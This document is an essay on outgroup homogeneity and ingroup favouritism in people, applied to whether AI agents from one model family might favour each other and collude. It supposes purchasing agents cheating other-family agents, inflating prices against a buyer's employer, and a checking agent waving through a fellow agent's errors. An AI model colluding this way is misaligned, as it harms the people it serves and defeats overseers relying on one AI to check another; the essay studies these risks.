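# Outgroup Homogeneity and Collusion Between AI Agents That Share a Training Lineage

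## What do outgroup homogeneity, shared lineage and collusion mean?

In social psychology, outgroup homogeneity is the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike, or harder to tell apart, than members of one's own. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, built a computer model in which this bias alone makes agents cooperate more within arbitrary groups than between them. Companies now use AI agents to buy, sell and negotiate, and many of those agents are derived from a small number of models. The same bias could in principle lead agents to favour others derived from the same model, and they might then work against the people they serve.

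Suppose twenty manufacturers each have a purchasing agent that swaps surplus components with other manufacturers' agents. Ten run on models from family A and ten on models from family B. Each agent trades every week with the same ten partners, five from each family. In any trade it can ship sound parts or pass off old stock. At first their choices show no pattern. Three months later the A agents reliably ship sound parts to one another and old stock to the B agents, though nobody told them to.

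This setting is only slightly ahead of current practice. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to close supplier deals at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. One buyer's agent wrote that it was Claude and was looking for ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". Because every agent in that market was a Claude, the project could not show whether they would treat outsiders worse.

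Several explanations fit the manufacturers' case. The A agents may remember each A partner separately but lump the B partners together, so that one bad shipment counts against all of them. The A agents may respond to the family name itself. Early trades between A agents may have gone well by luck, and each agent now reciprocates. An A agent may expect another A agent, facing the same choice, to choose as it does. Or the B agents may be worse partners. The shipping records could look much the same under each explanation, but the remedies would differ.

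### The trade as a game

Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating means shipping sound parts, which costs the sender *c* and gives the receiver a benefit *b*, where *b* > *c* > 0. The table uses Montrey and Shultz's format and shows the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

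| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **Agent defects** | *b* | 0 |

Defecting saves *c* whatever the partner does, so in a single trade it is always the better choice. If both agents reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the *b* − *c* they would get if both cooperated. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each gives up 2.

Repeated interaction changes the calculation because a partner can respond to how it was treated. Cooperating or defecting on that basis is called direct reciprocity. Let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q* the chance that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is then worth *pb* − *c* on average and defecting is worth *qb*, so cooperating is the better choice when (*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *p* must exceed *q* by more than 1/3. An agent that holds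 different values of *p* and *q* for insiders and outsiders will treat them differently, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

Ingroup favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. In a game, it appears as a higher rate of cooperation with insiders. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes two sources of it in people. One is a preference, which means putting more weight on insiders' welfare, and the other is a belief that insiders will behave better. In the trading game, a preference changes what the payoffs are worth to the agent, while a belief changes *p* and *q*. Both can raise cooperation with insiders, so the cooperation rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

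The gap between the rates of cooperation with insiders and outsiders does not show how it arose. Suppose the A agents cooperate in 80% of trades with insiders and 20% of trades with outsiders. They may have started at 20% with everyone and learned to trust their own family, or started at 80% with everyone and become less cooperative with outsiders. In the second case, A agents treat each other no better than before. Telling the two cases apart requires a baseline, such as the rate at which the same agents cooperate when they see no groups. In Montrey and Shultz's model, the favouritism comes from the loss of cooperation with outsiders.

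Cooperating less with outsiders is also different from being hostile to them. An agent that stops shipping sound parts to family B has withdrawn a benefit, but it may not be willing to give up anything to harm family B. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* makes this point about people, warning that a lack of cooperation should not be used as a proxy for competition.

### Lineage and label

Models share a training lineage, or belong to the same model family, if they descend from the same base model or come from the same developer's training process. The developer first trains a base model on a large body of text. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on other data. Each fine-tuned model has one parent, so the models form a family tree. Merging combines the weights of two or more parents, which is why *Reconstructing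 LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) leaves merged models out. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists a family of 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, which was made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Models can also be more or less closely related. Two models may share a base model, only a developer, or only training data. The Pythia models, which researchers often use for comparisons, share training data and a training recipe but no weights.

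A label is a visible mark of group membership, such as a model-family name or a colour, and it can be true or false. Labels often don't match lineages. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of smaller versions of its R1 model under its own name, although they started from Qwen models or Meta's Llama models. Because these versions also learned from a DeepSeek teacher, each arguably has two lineages under the definition above, and its name shows only part of that. A trading partner normally sees the name but not the weights, so an operator could write "family A" on a B agent's profile and the agent would receive any favour that the name alone attracts.

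### Four meanings of perceived similarity

"The agents cooperate because they see each other as similar" can mean at least four things. For a software agent, words like "see" and "believe" describe which records it keeps and which facts its choices depend on.

**Outgroup homogeneity** is the tendency to see outsiders as alike. An A agent with this bias might keep a separate record for each of its five A partners but one joint record for family B. When one B agent ships old stock, the joint record gets worse, which counts against the other four B agents too. The agent may be unable to tell which B agent it is dealing with, or it may know and still expect every B agent to behave like the rest. Giving each partner a clear and lasting identifier would fix the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

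Outgroup homogeneity is the belief that outsiders are all alike. It doesn't imply that insiders resemble oneself or each other. If anything it implies the reverse, since an agent with this bias sees its own group as more varied by comparison. So evidence that AI agents feel some kinship with their own model family, or recognise their own writing, is not by itself evidence of outgroup homogeneity.

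**We carry the same label.** Here the A agent responds to the shared name, even if it has never met the partner and has no view about how varied the B agents are. The label effect is the favouritism that a visible label produces without any history of interaction, so it should be tested when agents first meet. If hiding the family names removes the favouritism, the label caused it.

**We share a history.** Direct reciprocity gives two agents that have dealt well with each other a reason to continue. "History" here means past dealings, not common training, so an A agent can have a long history with a B agent and none with another copy of its own model. Once labels are visible, the influences of history and common training mix, because a good record with an A partner may raise an agent's trust in that partner or in the whole A family. The history effect is the favouritism that a record of past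 interaction adds when the label is already visible.

**Decision similarity** is the degree to which two agents choose alike when they face the same problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that an agent facing a near-copy of itself may conclude that the copy will make the same choice it does, so that cooperating looks better even in a single game. In the notation above, a perfect match puts *p* at 1 and *q* at 0, and cooperation is the better choice whenever *b* exceeds *c*. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

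Unlike outgroup homogeneity, decision similarity is a claim about likeness to oneself. It does not match model families exactly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that agents may behave alike because they share a design or a model, or because different developers trained on overlapping data. Agents with the same base model are exact copies only if they also have the same instructions, surrounding software and numerical precision in their weights. Two A agents whose owners gave them opposite orders may decide less alike than an A agent and a B agent with the same orders.

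### When favouritism becomes collusion

Two A agents that ship each other sound parts are cooperating, and both their owners gain. Collusion also requires that someone else loses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives its ordinary sense as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) instead emphasizes rules, defining collusion as several actors departing together from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense.

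A simpler definition, from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), requires neither secrecy nor intent, on the grounds that the victim suffers the same harm without them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) restates it as a comparison between an old and a new way that all the agents might behave. The new way is collusive relative to the old if there are at least two colluders, who all do better under it, and at least one victim, with every victim doing worse.

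The manufacturers' case shows why that comparison matters. While everyone cooperates, each agent earns 2 from each of ten partners, or 20 a week. If cooperation between the families collapses, each agent earns 2 from each of five insiders and nothing from five outsiders, or 10 a week. The A agents now favour their own family, but this is not collusion, because they have lost as much as the B agents and nobody has gained.

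Now suppose that the B agents go on shipping sound parts while the A agents cheat them. Each A agent earns 25 and each B agent only 5, which meets the condition. I would still hesitate

 to call it collusion, because each A agent profits from the cheating on its own account and would do so if no other A agent existed. The harm becomes collusive when cooperation among the A agents produces it. An A agent that sells and an A agent that buys might settle on an inflated price, for instance, which the buyer's employer then pays. Or an A agent with the job of checking invoices might wave through the errors of another A agent. That second case matters beyond purchasing, since many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on one system checking another.

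Collusion between AI agents is cooperation that serves the agents, or their task, and harms a third party such as a user, customer or overseer. It is harder to say whether the agents must also communicate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* requires communication, though it counts indirect messages and the observation of past actions. On that view, agents that don't communicate are only coordinating. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that the choices of AI agents may line up because of a common cause. Shared training is an obvious candidate, since two copies of one model might overcharge the same customer without communicating. A definition that requires communication would exclude this kind of case, where shared lineage matters most.

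### What counts as an advantage

To test whether favouritism needs a real advantage, experimenters typically use minimal groups, which they create by dividing participants arbitrarily. The answer depends on what "advantage" means, and the word has three senses that are easily confused.

One is a payoff from favouring the group. If a customer awarded next year's contracts to whichever family had the higher total earnings, an A agent would have a material reason to help other A agents. Models of conflict between groups work this way. Montrey and Shultz observe that group membership in these models may be arbitrary at first but still matters to the competition.

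An agent may also favour its own family because the family label carries information. If A agents ship sound parts more often than B agents, the label is a useful guide to how a stranger will behave, and even an agent with no attachment to its family would use it. The same is true of decision similarity when it is genuine. An A agent that cooperates with another A agent because the two choose alike is relying on a label that predicts behaviour. If they do not choose alike, its favouritism rests on a mistake rather than a real advantage.

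The remaining sense is the ordinary value of cooperating with anyone, the *b* − *c* that two agents earn together. Every prisoner's dilemma includes this value, and it gives no reason to choose an insider over an outsider. A real advantage therefore means a group payoff or an informative label. Removing both leaves *b* − *c*, without which the agents would have no cooperation to lose.

The result of the test depends on when it is applied. A family name may predict nothing in the first week, but once the B agents have begun to answer bad shipments with bad shipments, it predicts very well how they will treat an A agent. *p* and *q* for outsiders are then both close to zero, and an A agent that ships them sound parts loses 1 and gets nothing back. Favouring its own family is now its best choice, even though it earns 10 a week, down from the 20 it earned when everyone cooperated regardless of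 family. Evidence that favouritism benefits an agent now is therefore weak evidence that the agent began favouring its family because doing so was advantageous.

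## Why do people see members of other groups as alike?

In an early study of outgroup homogeneity, Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed Princeton and Rutgers students a video of one student making a choice, then asked what share of students at that person's university would choose the same way. Viewers gave higher estimates when the student attended the other university. This inference makes sense for anyone who believes the other university's students are all alike, because one member of a uniform group is a good guide to the rest. The A agents reason the same way when they hold one B agent's bad shipment against all the other B agents.

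Students know more people at their own university, so they may simply have met more variety there. Judd and Park (1988), in *Out-Group Homogeneity*, used arbitrary groups instead. They divided participants into those who supposedly overestimated the number of dots in a picture and those who supposedly underestimated it. Some expected to compete with the other group, and others expected to cooperate with it. Those who expected to compete saw the other group as more uniform than their own. *Our Robots, Our Team* notes that the effect occurs in competition even when people have equal information about both groups, so unequal knowledge is not necessary. But the participants who showed the effect expected to compete, so this result doesn't show whether an arbitrary division is enough by itself.

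### How researchers measure it

Devos, Comby and Deschamps (1996), in *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability*, sort the usual measures into a few types. Measures of dispersion capture how much participants think a group's members vary on a trait. A participant might mark where the most and least extroverted members fall on a line, or distribute 100 imaginary members among six categories from "very introvert" to "very extrovert". The researcher calculates the range or standard deviation from the answers. For measures of stereotypicality, participants estimate what percentage of the group fits its stereotype and what percentage contradicts it. For global measures, they judge how alike the members are.

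The scores can disagree because a stereotype describes a group's average, while dispersion is how far its members differ from that average. Someone may believe that 95% of Swiss people are hard-working and also that they range from fairly diligent to obsessive. That person's answers would make the Swiss look uniform on a measure of stereotypicality but varied on a measure of dispersion. Devos and colleagues report that when Park and Judd compared the techniques in 1990, dispersion and stereotypicality were uncorrelated, and global ratings were only weakly related to either. Many studies nevertheless use only one measure.

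Memory tests instead measure whether people can tell individuals apart. Reggev, Brodie and colleagues (2020), in *Human Face-Selective Cortex Does Not Distinguish between Members of a Racial Outgroup*, cite an analysis of American police line-ups in which White witnesses correctly identified 60% of perpetrators in line-ups of White people but only 45% in line-ups of Black people. A witness can confuse two men's faces without believing that the men have similar characters.

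On any measure, people may rate another group as more uniform than their own because it really is, so a difference in scores doesn't prove that they are mistaken. Guinote and colleagues (2002) had high-power and low-power groups interact, and their results suggest that members of the high-power groups varied more. Powerful people may therefore be partly right to see the powerless as alike. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* compared people's judgements with the self-ratings of random samples of group members. People overestimated how closely outsiders fitted their group's stereotype, so at least part of the effect is a mistake.

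### More contact with one's own group

The simplest explanation is that people know more members of their own group. In a model that Linville, Fischer and Salovey published in 1989, people store examples of each group in memory, which may be individuals, subgroups or stereotyped images. When asked how much a group varies on a trait, they recall some examples, arrange them along that trait and judge the spread. They do this the same way for both groups, but they have more examples from their own.

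A group can seem less varied to an observer simply because they have met fewer of its members. Suppose that a trait has the same variance, σ², in both groups, and that an observer judges variability by averaging the squared distances of the *n* people they have met from the mean of that sample. The expected result is σ²(*n* − 1)/*n*, so an observer who has met ten insiders and two outsiders will perceive, on average, 90% of the true variance among insiders but only 50% among outsiders. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the average, but if the trait follows a normal distribution, the corrected estimate is still too low about 68% of the time with two people and 56% of the time with ten.

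In *An Information Sampling Explanation for the In-Group Heterogeneity Effect*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2020) used computer simulations to show that observing more of one's own group than of other groups makes the others seem more alike. This held under a wide range of assumptions about how people learn, even when they process their information rationally. On this account, an observer can see outsiders as alike without disliking them or even having a concept of "us".

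Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Linville and her colleagues found the effect between age groups and between ethnic groups of students, but hardly at all between male and female students, who presumably know both sexes about equally well. In Bangladesh, Islam and Hewstone (1993) found that Hindus and Muslims who had more contact with the other group saw it as more varied. Stephan (1977) is an exception, because the 750 Anglo, Chicano and Black schoolchildren in that study apparently saw the two other ethnic groups as more varied than their own.

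Judd and Park's result is also hard to explain this way, because their participants had no more information about one group than the other. Defenders of the explanation reply that everyone knows at least one member of their own group very well, namely themselves. They would have to give the same reply in the manufacturers' case, where each A agent trades equally often with both families and could know family A better only through knowing itself.

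### Individuals for insiders, a summary for outsiders

Park and Rothbart (1982) suggested a dual-storage model. As Brauer (2001) describes it, people judge members of other groups mainly from information about the group as a whole. They judge members of their own group from information about the group and about particular members, including themselves.

In Judd and Park's more detailed account, people form a summary of each group, including how much its members vary, and also store facts about individuals. They judge the outgroup from the summary alone. When they judge their own group, they also recall individuals, who seldom fit the summary exactly, and this raises their estimate of the group's variety. The bias thus arises when people make the judgement, even if they have stored the same amount about both groups.

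Tests of the model have had mixed results. Codol (1984) asked people to think of their own group with and without themselves in it, and the effect was stronger when they included themselves. Park and Judd then had people think aloud while judging the groups. As the model predicts, people mentioned themselves more often when judging their own group. But they mentioned individuals more often when judging the outgroup, which the model does not predict. They seemed to think of their own group mainly in terms of subgroups.

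Park, Ryan and Judd (1992) asked business and engineering students to list the kinds of student in each subject, and the students listed more kinds for their own. The larger this difference, the stronger the outgroup homogeneity effect. In another study, people who had first considered a group's subgroups saw the group as more varied. How varied a group seems may therefore depend more on how finely people categorize its members than on their memories of particular people.

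### The comparison being made

Self-categorisation theory explains the effect by the comparisons people make. People can think of themselves as human beings, as members of a group or as individuals. Thinking in terms of groups makes the members of each group seem more alike and the groups more different, while thinking in terms of individuals makes the differences between members more noticeable. People often compare insiders with one another but outsiders with "us", so they judge insiders as individuals and outsiders as a group. The asymmetry should disappear if they judge both as groups.

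Haslam and colleagues (1995) tested this prediction with Australian students. The students chose the five traits that best typified Australians or Americans, then estimated what percentage of that nation had each trait. Students who described only one nation saw Americans as more uniform than Australians. When students were asked to describe both nations, the difference disappeared because they saw Australians as more uniform, while their view of Americans did not change.

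Contact doesn't easily explain this result, because the instructions could not have changed how many Australians the students had met. But contact could still matter in other settings, even if the theory is right. Devos and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings, and that it would be more useful to work out when each one applies.

### Faces in the brain

Some outgroup homogeneity may arise before people make any judgement about character. Reggev and colleagues scanned the brains of 29 White participants as they viewed pairs of faces and decided whether both showed the same person. The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, becomes less active when a face repeats and recovers when a new one appears. It recovered when participants saw two different White men, but not when they saw two different Black men. The photographs do not seem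 to explain the difference, since the Black men's pictures were about as similar to one another as the White men's on a standard index (0.717 and 0.715). The main analysis included only male faces because pilot work had found a reliable effect only for them.

Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, did not find the same bias. They scanned 28 East Asian and 29 White participants, and the drop in response to repeated faces did not depend on the viewer's own race. The results may differ partly because Reggev and colleagues asked participants to compare identities, whereas Wang and colleagues asked them to press a button whenever a green cross appeared. Wang and colleagues did find that people of the same race had more consistent patterns of brain response to own-race faces.

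The same study tested an artificial neural network that had learned to identify people from 2.6 million photographs. It matched people's judgements of identity better for White faces, a bias that Wang and colleagues attribute to its training images. They note that training on non-White faces can reverse such a bias. Such a network has no race or loyalties, so unequal exposure alone can make some groups' faces harder to tell apart.

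### A small effect that can reverse

When researchers pool the human studies, the average effect is reliable but small. It is stronger for real, enduring groups than for groups created in a laboratory. The number of published demonstrations can make the effect seem more general than it is. Devos and colleagues describe more than 40 studies, but their table omits research that found no difference between the groups. Judd and colleagues (1995) note that nearly all the research had used "safe" groups, such as people who overestimate or underestimate the number of dots.

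Minorities can show the reverse pattern. Simon and Brown (1987) divided participants into groups, supposedly by their performance on a perceptual task, and told them how large each group was. Members of a minority saw their own group as more uniform, while other participants saw the outgroup as more uniform. The result depended on the size of the participants' own group, not the other group's, and people who belonged to neither group showed no consistent tendency to see smaller groups as more uniform. This suggests that the minority members were not simply assuming that small groups are uniform. Simon and Brown argue that being in a minority threatens people's self-esteem, and that they respond by emphasizing their group's unity.

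Which group's members seem more alike also depends on what people are judging. Kelly (1989) asked British Labour supporters to judge both Labour and the Conservatives. They saw Labour members as more uniform than Conservatives in their political views, but more varied in their personalities.

These reversals are a problem for any theory that explains ingroup favouritism by outgroup homogeneity alone. Under such a theory, minorities who see their own group as the more uniform one should favour its members less. Yet Simon and Brown found that minority members identified with their group more strongly than other participants did.

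### Does it lead to worse treatment?

People can see outsiders as alike without disliking them. Judd and colleagues distinguish outgroup homogeneity from ethnocentrism (viewing one's own group more favourably and giving it more rewards). Surveys of existing attitudes offer little evidence that one leads to the other. Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011), in *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination*, note that most of the 200 or more studies on perceived variability examine its causes rather than its effects. They also report that Judd and colleagues found no significant correlation between stereotyping and prejudice among White Americans in four studies.

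Experiments that change how varied a group appears provide better evidence. Wilder (1978) gave participants the opinions of a fictitious four-person outgroup on two lawsuits. Participants gave more money to their own group, and less to the outgroup, when the outgroup was unanimous than when one of its members dissented. Devos and colleagues describe two later experiments that varied the uniformity of both groups. Making the outgroup more uniform increased favouritism, but making the ingroup more uniform had no effect. Brauer and Er-rafiy question whether perceived variability caused Wilder's result, because participants may have thought that a group with a dissenter had worked harder and deserved more. They make a similar criticism of one of the later experiments.

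Their own four experiments used real groups. In one, 63 French students marked the spelling errors in a travel journal about Morocco. One version described Moroccans as a single group, while the other described farmers, working women, elderly people and other subgroups. Two weeks later, students who had read about subgroups scored 9.23 on a prejudice scale from 1 to 28, compared with 12.95 for the others. But the researchers assigned whole classes to each version, and there were only four, so differences between classes could explain some of the gap.

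In a more tightly controlled experiment, groups of three French women exchanged questionnaire answers with what they believed was a group of Chinese students in the next room. The Chinese group's answers had the same average in both conditions but were more varied in one. Participants then divided some objects and an imaginary €100 between the two groups. Those who had seen the more varied answers favoured their own group less, although they were no more interested in meeting or working with the Chinese students. The remaining experiments measured whether participants helped an Arab woman who had dropped the contents of her purse, and how they rated an Arab candidate in a simulated hiring decision. Emphasising differences among Arabs reduced discrimination in both.

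The experiments provide causal evidence that the interventions changed how people treated outsiders, but it is less clear that they did so by changing perceived variability. In the first two experiments, perceived variability statistically accounted for part of the effect, but a text about farmers and working women might also make Moroccans seem more familiar. The experiment with the Chinese group comes closest to ruling this out, because it changed only the spread of the answers. Neither experiment included a neutral condition, so the difference in treatment could mean that a uniform portrayal made people treat outsiders worse, or that a varied one made people treat them better.

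Causation may also run in the opposite direction, so that preparing to treat someone badly makes that person seem less of an individual. Worchel and Andreoli (1978) found that people who expected to give someone electric shocks mainly remembered impersonal details, such as the person's age and place of residence, while people who expected to give a reward mainly remembered the person's name and traits.

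*Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* (2024) found that participants generalised one outsider's negative behaviour to the whole outgroup, but did not do the same with positive behaviour. With their own group, they generalised from both equally. A simple failure to tell outsiders apart would not explain this difference, because it would lead people to generalise good and bad behaviour alike. Participants seem to have been readier to see outsiders as uniformly competitive than as uniformly cooperative, which suggests that existing stereotypes affected what they generalised.

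Existing attitudes may matter in Brauer and Er-rafiy's experiments too. They chose outgroups that were important to their French participants and predicted less discrimination specifically for outgroups that people already viewed negatively. Their results are good evidence that seeing a group as more varied can weaken an existing bias against it, but much weaker evidence that seeing strangers as alike can create a bias against them when people had no prior reason to dislike them.

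## Do people need a real advantage to favour their own group?

People slightly favour their own group over strangers they have no prior reason to dislike. The evidence comes from experiments on minimal groups, whose members share no history, interest or contact. Psychologists still disagree about whether participants favour their group for its own sake or because they expect, often wrongly, to get something in return.

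A label alone may be enough to produce some bias, although an early experiment first suggested otherwise. *Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) describes how Rabbie and Horwitz (1969) randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who did not know one another into green and blue groups. Some of the children then learned that a coin toss would give transistor radios to one group and nothing to the other. These children rated members of their own group more favourably, whereas children who shared only a colour apparently did not. But when Rabbie and Horwitz later enlarged that comparison group, they found some bias there too.

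### Dividing money between strangers

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) removed even more of what normally makes a group. They showed boys aged 14 and 15 pairs of abstract paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and asked which they preferred. They then assigned each boy at random to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, and told him privately which group he was in and that it was based on his taste. No boy knew who else was in either group.

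Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never give money to himself, but he knew that the others were doing the same task and that his pay would be whatever they awarded him. Critics later emphasized this detail.

The boys picked one column from each of several matrices with two rows of numbers. In one matrix, the columns ranged from 18 points for the Klee member and 5 for the Kandinsky member to the reverse, and each column added up to 23. More than 70% of the boys favoured their own group. The average choice fell between giving their own group 14 points and the other 9, and giving them 13 and 10, about a third of the way from an even split to the most biased option.

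Another matrix made favouritism expensive.

| Klee member | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kandinsky member** | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A boy in the Kandinsky group who wanted the most for his own side should pick the left-hand column, which gives his fellow member 19 points and the Klee member 25. Each step to the right takes one point from the Kandinsky member and two from the Klee member, so the Kandinsky member catches up and then pulls ahead. Brown reports that the average choice lay between 13 points each and 12 for the Kandinsky member against 11 for the Klee member. The boys gave up six to seven of their own group's points so that their group would not fall behind. Together, the two recipients lost 18 to 21 points that the experimenters would otherwise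 have given them.

Thirteen points each is also the fair choice, so this average could mean that the boys mostly wanted equality. To separate the motives, the experimenters showed each matrix twice, swapping the groups' rows the second time. A boy who wants equality picks the middle column both times, and one who wants the largest total picks the left-hand column both times. A boy who wants the biggest lead for his group picks opposite ends, so the distance between his two choices measures how much he wants his group to be ahead. Researchers call this a "pull" score, and *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations* gives its range as −12 to +12.

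Tajfel and colleagues found that the total payout had no significant effect on the boys' choices. Their own group's profit did matter, but the difference between the groups had the clearest effect, which the experimenters considered the important result. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, point out that Tajfel's team saw it as evidence against purely economic explanations, because the boys accepted less money for their group in order to be relatively better off.

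Researchers have replicated the basic result many times. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, to varying degrees. The paper also notes that favouritism grows when participants believe they chose their group and shrinks when experimenters emphasise egalitarian values.

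The number of groups may matter too. In *The minimal group paradigm*, Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995) divided participants into three groups instead of two and found no significant favouritism. They called the study preliminary. If the result holds, a market with several model families could show less favouritism than one with only two, such as the manufacturers' market.

### Similarity without groups, and groups without similarity

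Members of the Klee group supposedly shared a taste in art as well as a label, so the boys might have been favouring people like themselves. The psychologist Milton Rokeach had argued in 1960 that much prejudice arises because people assume that outsiders hold different beliefs. If that were right, people should favour those who are similar to them even when there are no groups, and belonging to the same group should produce little favouritism without similarity.

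Billig and Tajfel (1973) tested the two separately. Their participants again divided rewards between other people, under one of four conditions. Brown reports the scores below on a scale from −12 to +12, where positive numbers mean favouritism.

| | No groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| **No similarity** | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| **Similarity** | +1.0 | +3.9 |

With neither groups nor similarity, participants showed no favouritism (a score of −0.2). With similarity alone, they learned that some recipients had preferred the same kind of painting as they had, but the experimenters never mentioned groups. The score rose to +1.0, which was not significantly above zero. With groups alone, the experimenters told participants that a coin toss had decided their group and said nothing about taste. Participants still favoured their own group, with a score of +2.0, which was significantly above zero. When the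 experimenters based the groups on taste, combining groups and similarity, the score was +3.9.

The group label thus had a larger effect than similarity. On average, adding groups raised the score by 2.55 points and adding similarity raised it by 1.55. The effect of similarity was statistically significant overall and about three-fifths as large as the effect of groups, though Brown calls it much weaker. The +1.0 for similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that similarity does nothing without a group, and a larger experiment might have found a small effect.

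The experiment tested whether people favour others who resemble them in some trivial way, and whether they favour others who carry the same trivial label. People clearly favoured those who shared their label even without the resemblance, which in the terms used for AI agents is a label effect. The experiment did not test decision similarity, because a shared taste in abstract art barely predicts how someone will divide money. It also did not test outgroup homogeneity, because the experimenters did not vary how alike the outsiders seemed to be.

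Most later experiments gave similar results. Allen and Wilder (1975) varied how similar the outgroup's artistic and political beliefs were to the participant's own, and participants discriminated equally against similar and dissimilar outgroups. Diehl (1988) found more discrimination against a similar outgroup. According to *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, people even favoured groups whose members they had previously said they disliked. In at least one exception, Hewstone and colleagues (1981) asked participants to hand out penalties instead of rewards, and those who were not in groups but knew who was similar to them showed a bias.

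Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn (1980) confirmed that people favour their own group even when they know it was assigned at random. Participants divided rewards freely instead of choosing from the columns of Tajfel's matrices, and they still gave more to their own group, which shows that the matrices had not created the effect.

There is only poor evidence for Gerard and Hoyt's (1974) objection that participants discriminated because they guessed the experimenters wanted them to. Billig (1973) had people who had finished the experiment explain the task to the next participants, reasoning that anyone who had sensed a demand to discriminate would pass it on. Only one person did, and the new participants discriminated slightly less, if anything. St. Claire and Turner (1982) asked people outside the groups to predict how members would behave, and these outsiders mostly predicted equal shares.

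### Expecting something in return

Locksley and her colleagues also told some participants how others had supposedly divided rewards in earlier trials. As Durrheim and colleagues describe the results, participants who heard that outsiders had treated them better than insiders no longer favoured their own group, while favouritism could grow when they heard that insiders had treated them well. This suggests that participants cared about what they would receive, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed loyalty to the group label.

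In Tajfel's experiment, each boy's pay depended on what the other boys awarded him. Rabbie, Schot and Visser argued that participants favoured insiders because they expected insiders to favour them. To test this, they told some participants that only awards from insiders would count towards their pay, and others that only awards from outsiders would. Participants gave more to the group they depended on, even when that group was the outsiders.

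Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, removed the dependence entirely for some participants by paying them a fixed sum that nobody else's decisions could affect. Those participants showed no ingroup bias. Karp and colleagues concluded that people in the standard experiment pursue their own interests with a strategy that cannot work. Giving an insider more money does not make other insiders more generous, because nobody sees the others' choices.

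The earlier condition for cooperating, (*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*, shows the mistake. A partner who cannot see the agent's choice is equally likely to cooperate either way, so *p* equals *q* and the left-hand side is zero. Believing that insiders are generous raises *p* and *q* equally, so an insider becomes a more welcome partner, but there is still no selfish reason to be generous in return. To favour insiders out of self-interest, people must feel that their own choice somehow affects the insider's.

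In *Bilateral dependency and the minimal group paradigm*, Jin, Yamagishi and Kiyonari (1996) found that participants favoured their group when everyone's rewards depended on each other's decisions, but not when their own rewards were independent of what others decided. In a second experiment, only participants who felt an illusion of control over the outcome favoured their group. This illusion resembles reasoning from decision similarity, except that these participants had no good reason to think that members of their group would decide as they did.

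Yamagishi, Jin and Kiyonari (1999) developed these findings into a theory of bounded generalised reciprocity. According to the theory, people expect help they give to be returned only within their own group, though not necessarily by the person they helped. Helping insiders therefore protects their reputation as good members. The theory predicts that favouritism will disappear if the partner does not know which group the participant belongs to, because a partner from the same group then has no reason to expect special treatment.

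A partial replication with 73 participants supported the prediction. When participants believed their partner did not know their group, they cooperated no more with insiders than with outsiders. As the inequality implies, expecting the partner to cooperate was not enough by itself to make participants cooperate.

Yamagishi and his colleagues also changed the order of moves in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants cooperated more with members of their own group when both players chose at the same time, but treated both groups equally when they moved first and knew that their partner would see the choice. Moving first let them influence their partner's response directly, so they didn't have to rely on a vague expectation about the group.

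People may also favour insiders because they expect outsiders to discriminate against them and want to restore the balance. Ng (1981) told some participants that they alone controlled how two other people would share a sum of money, and told others that an outsider had equal control. Participants with sole control divided the money equally, while those with joint control slightly favoured their own group. But the study had only 22 participants, and the instructions about joint control may simply have drawn more attention to the groups.

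### The social-identity answer

Tajfel and Turner (1979) gave a different explanation, social identity theory. People base part of their self-esteem on the groups they belong to, and they judge a group by comparing it with others. In a minimal group experiment, money is the only basis for comparison, so participants make their group look better by giving it more. This explains why the boys gave up points for their own group to keep it ahead of the other. Someone who expected insiders to repay generosity should have given the Kandinsky member all 19 points, whatever the Klee member got.

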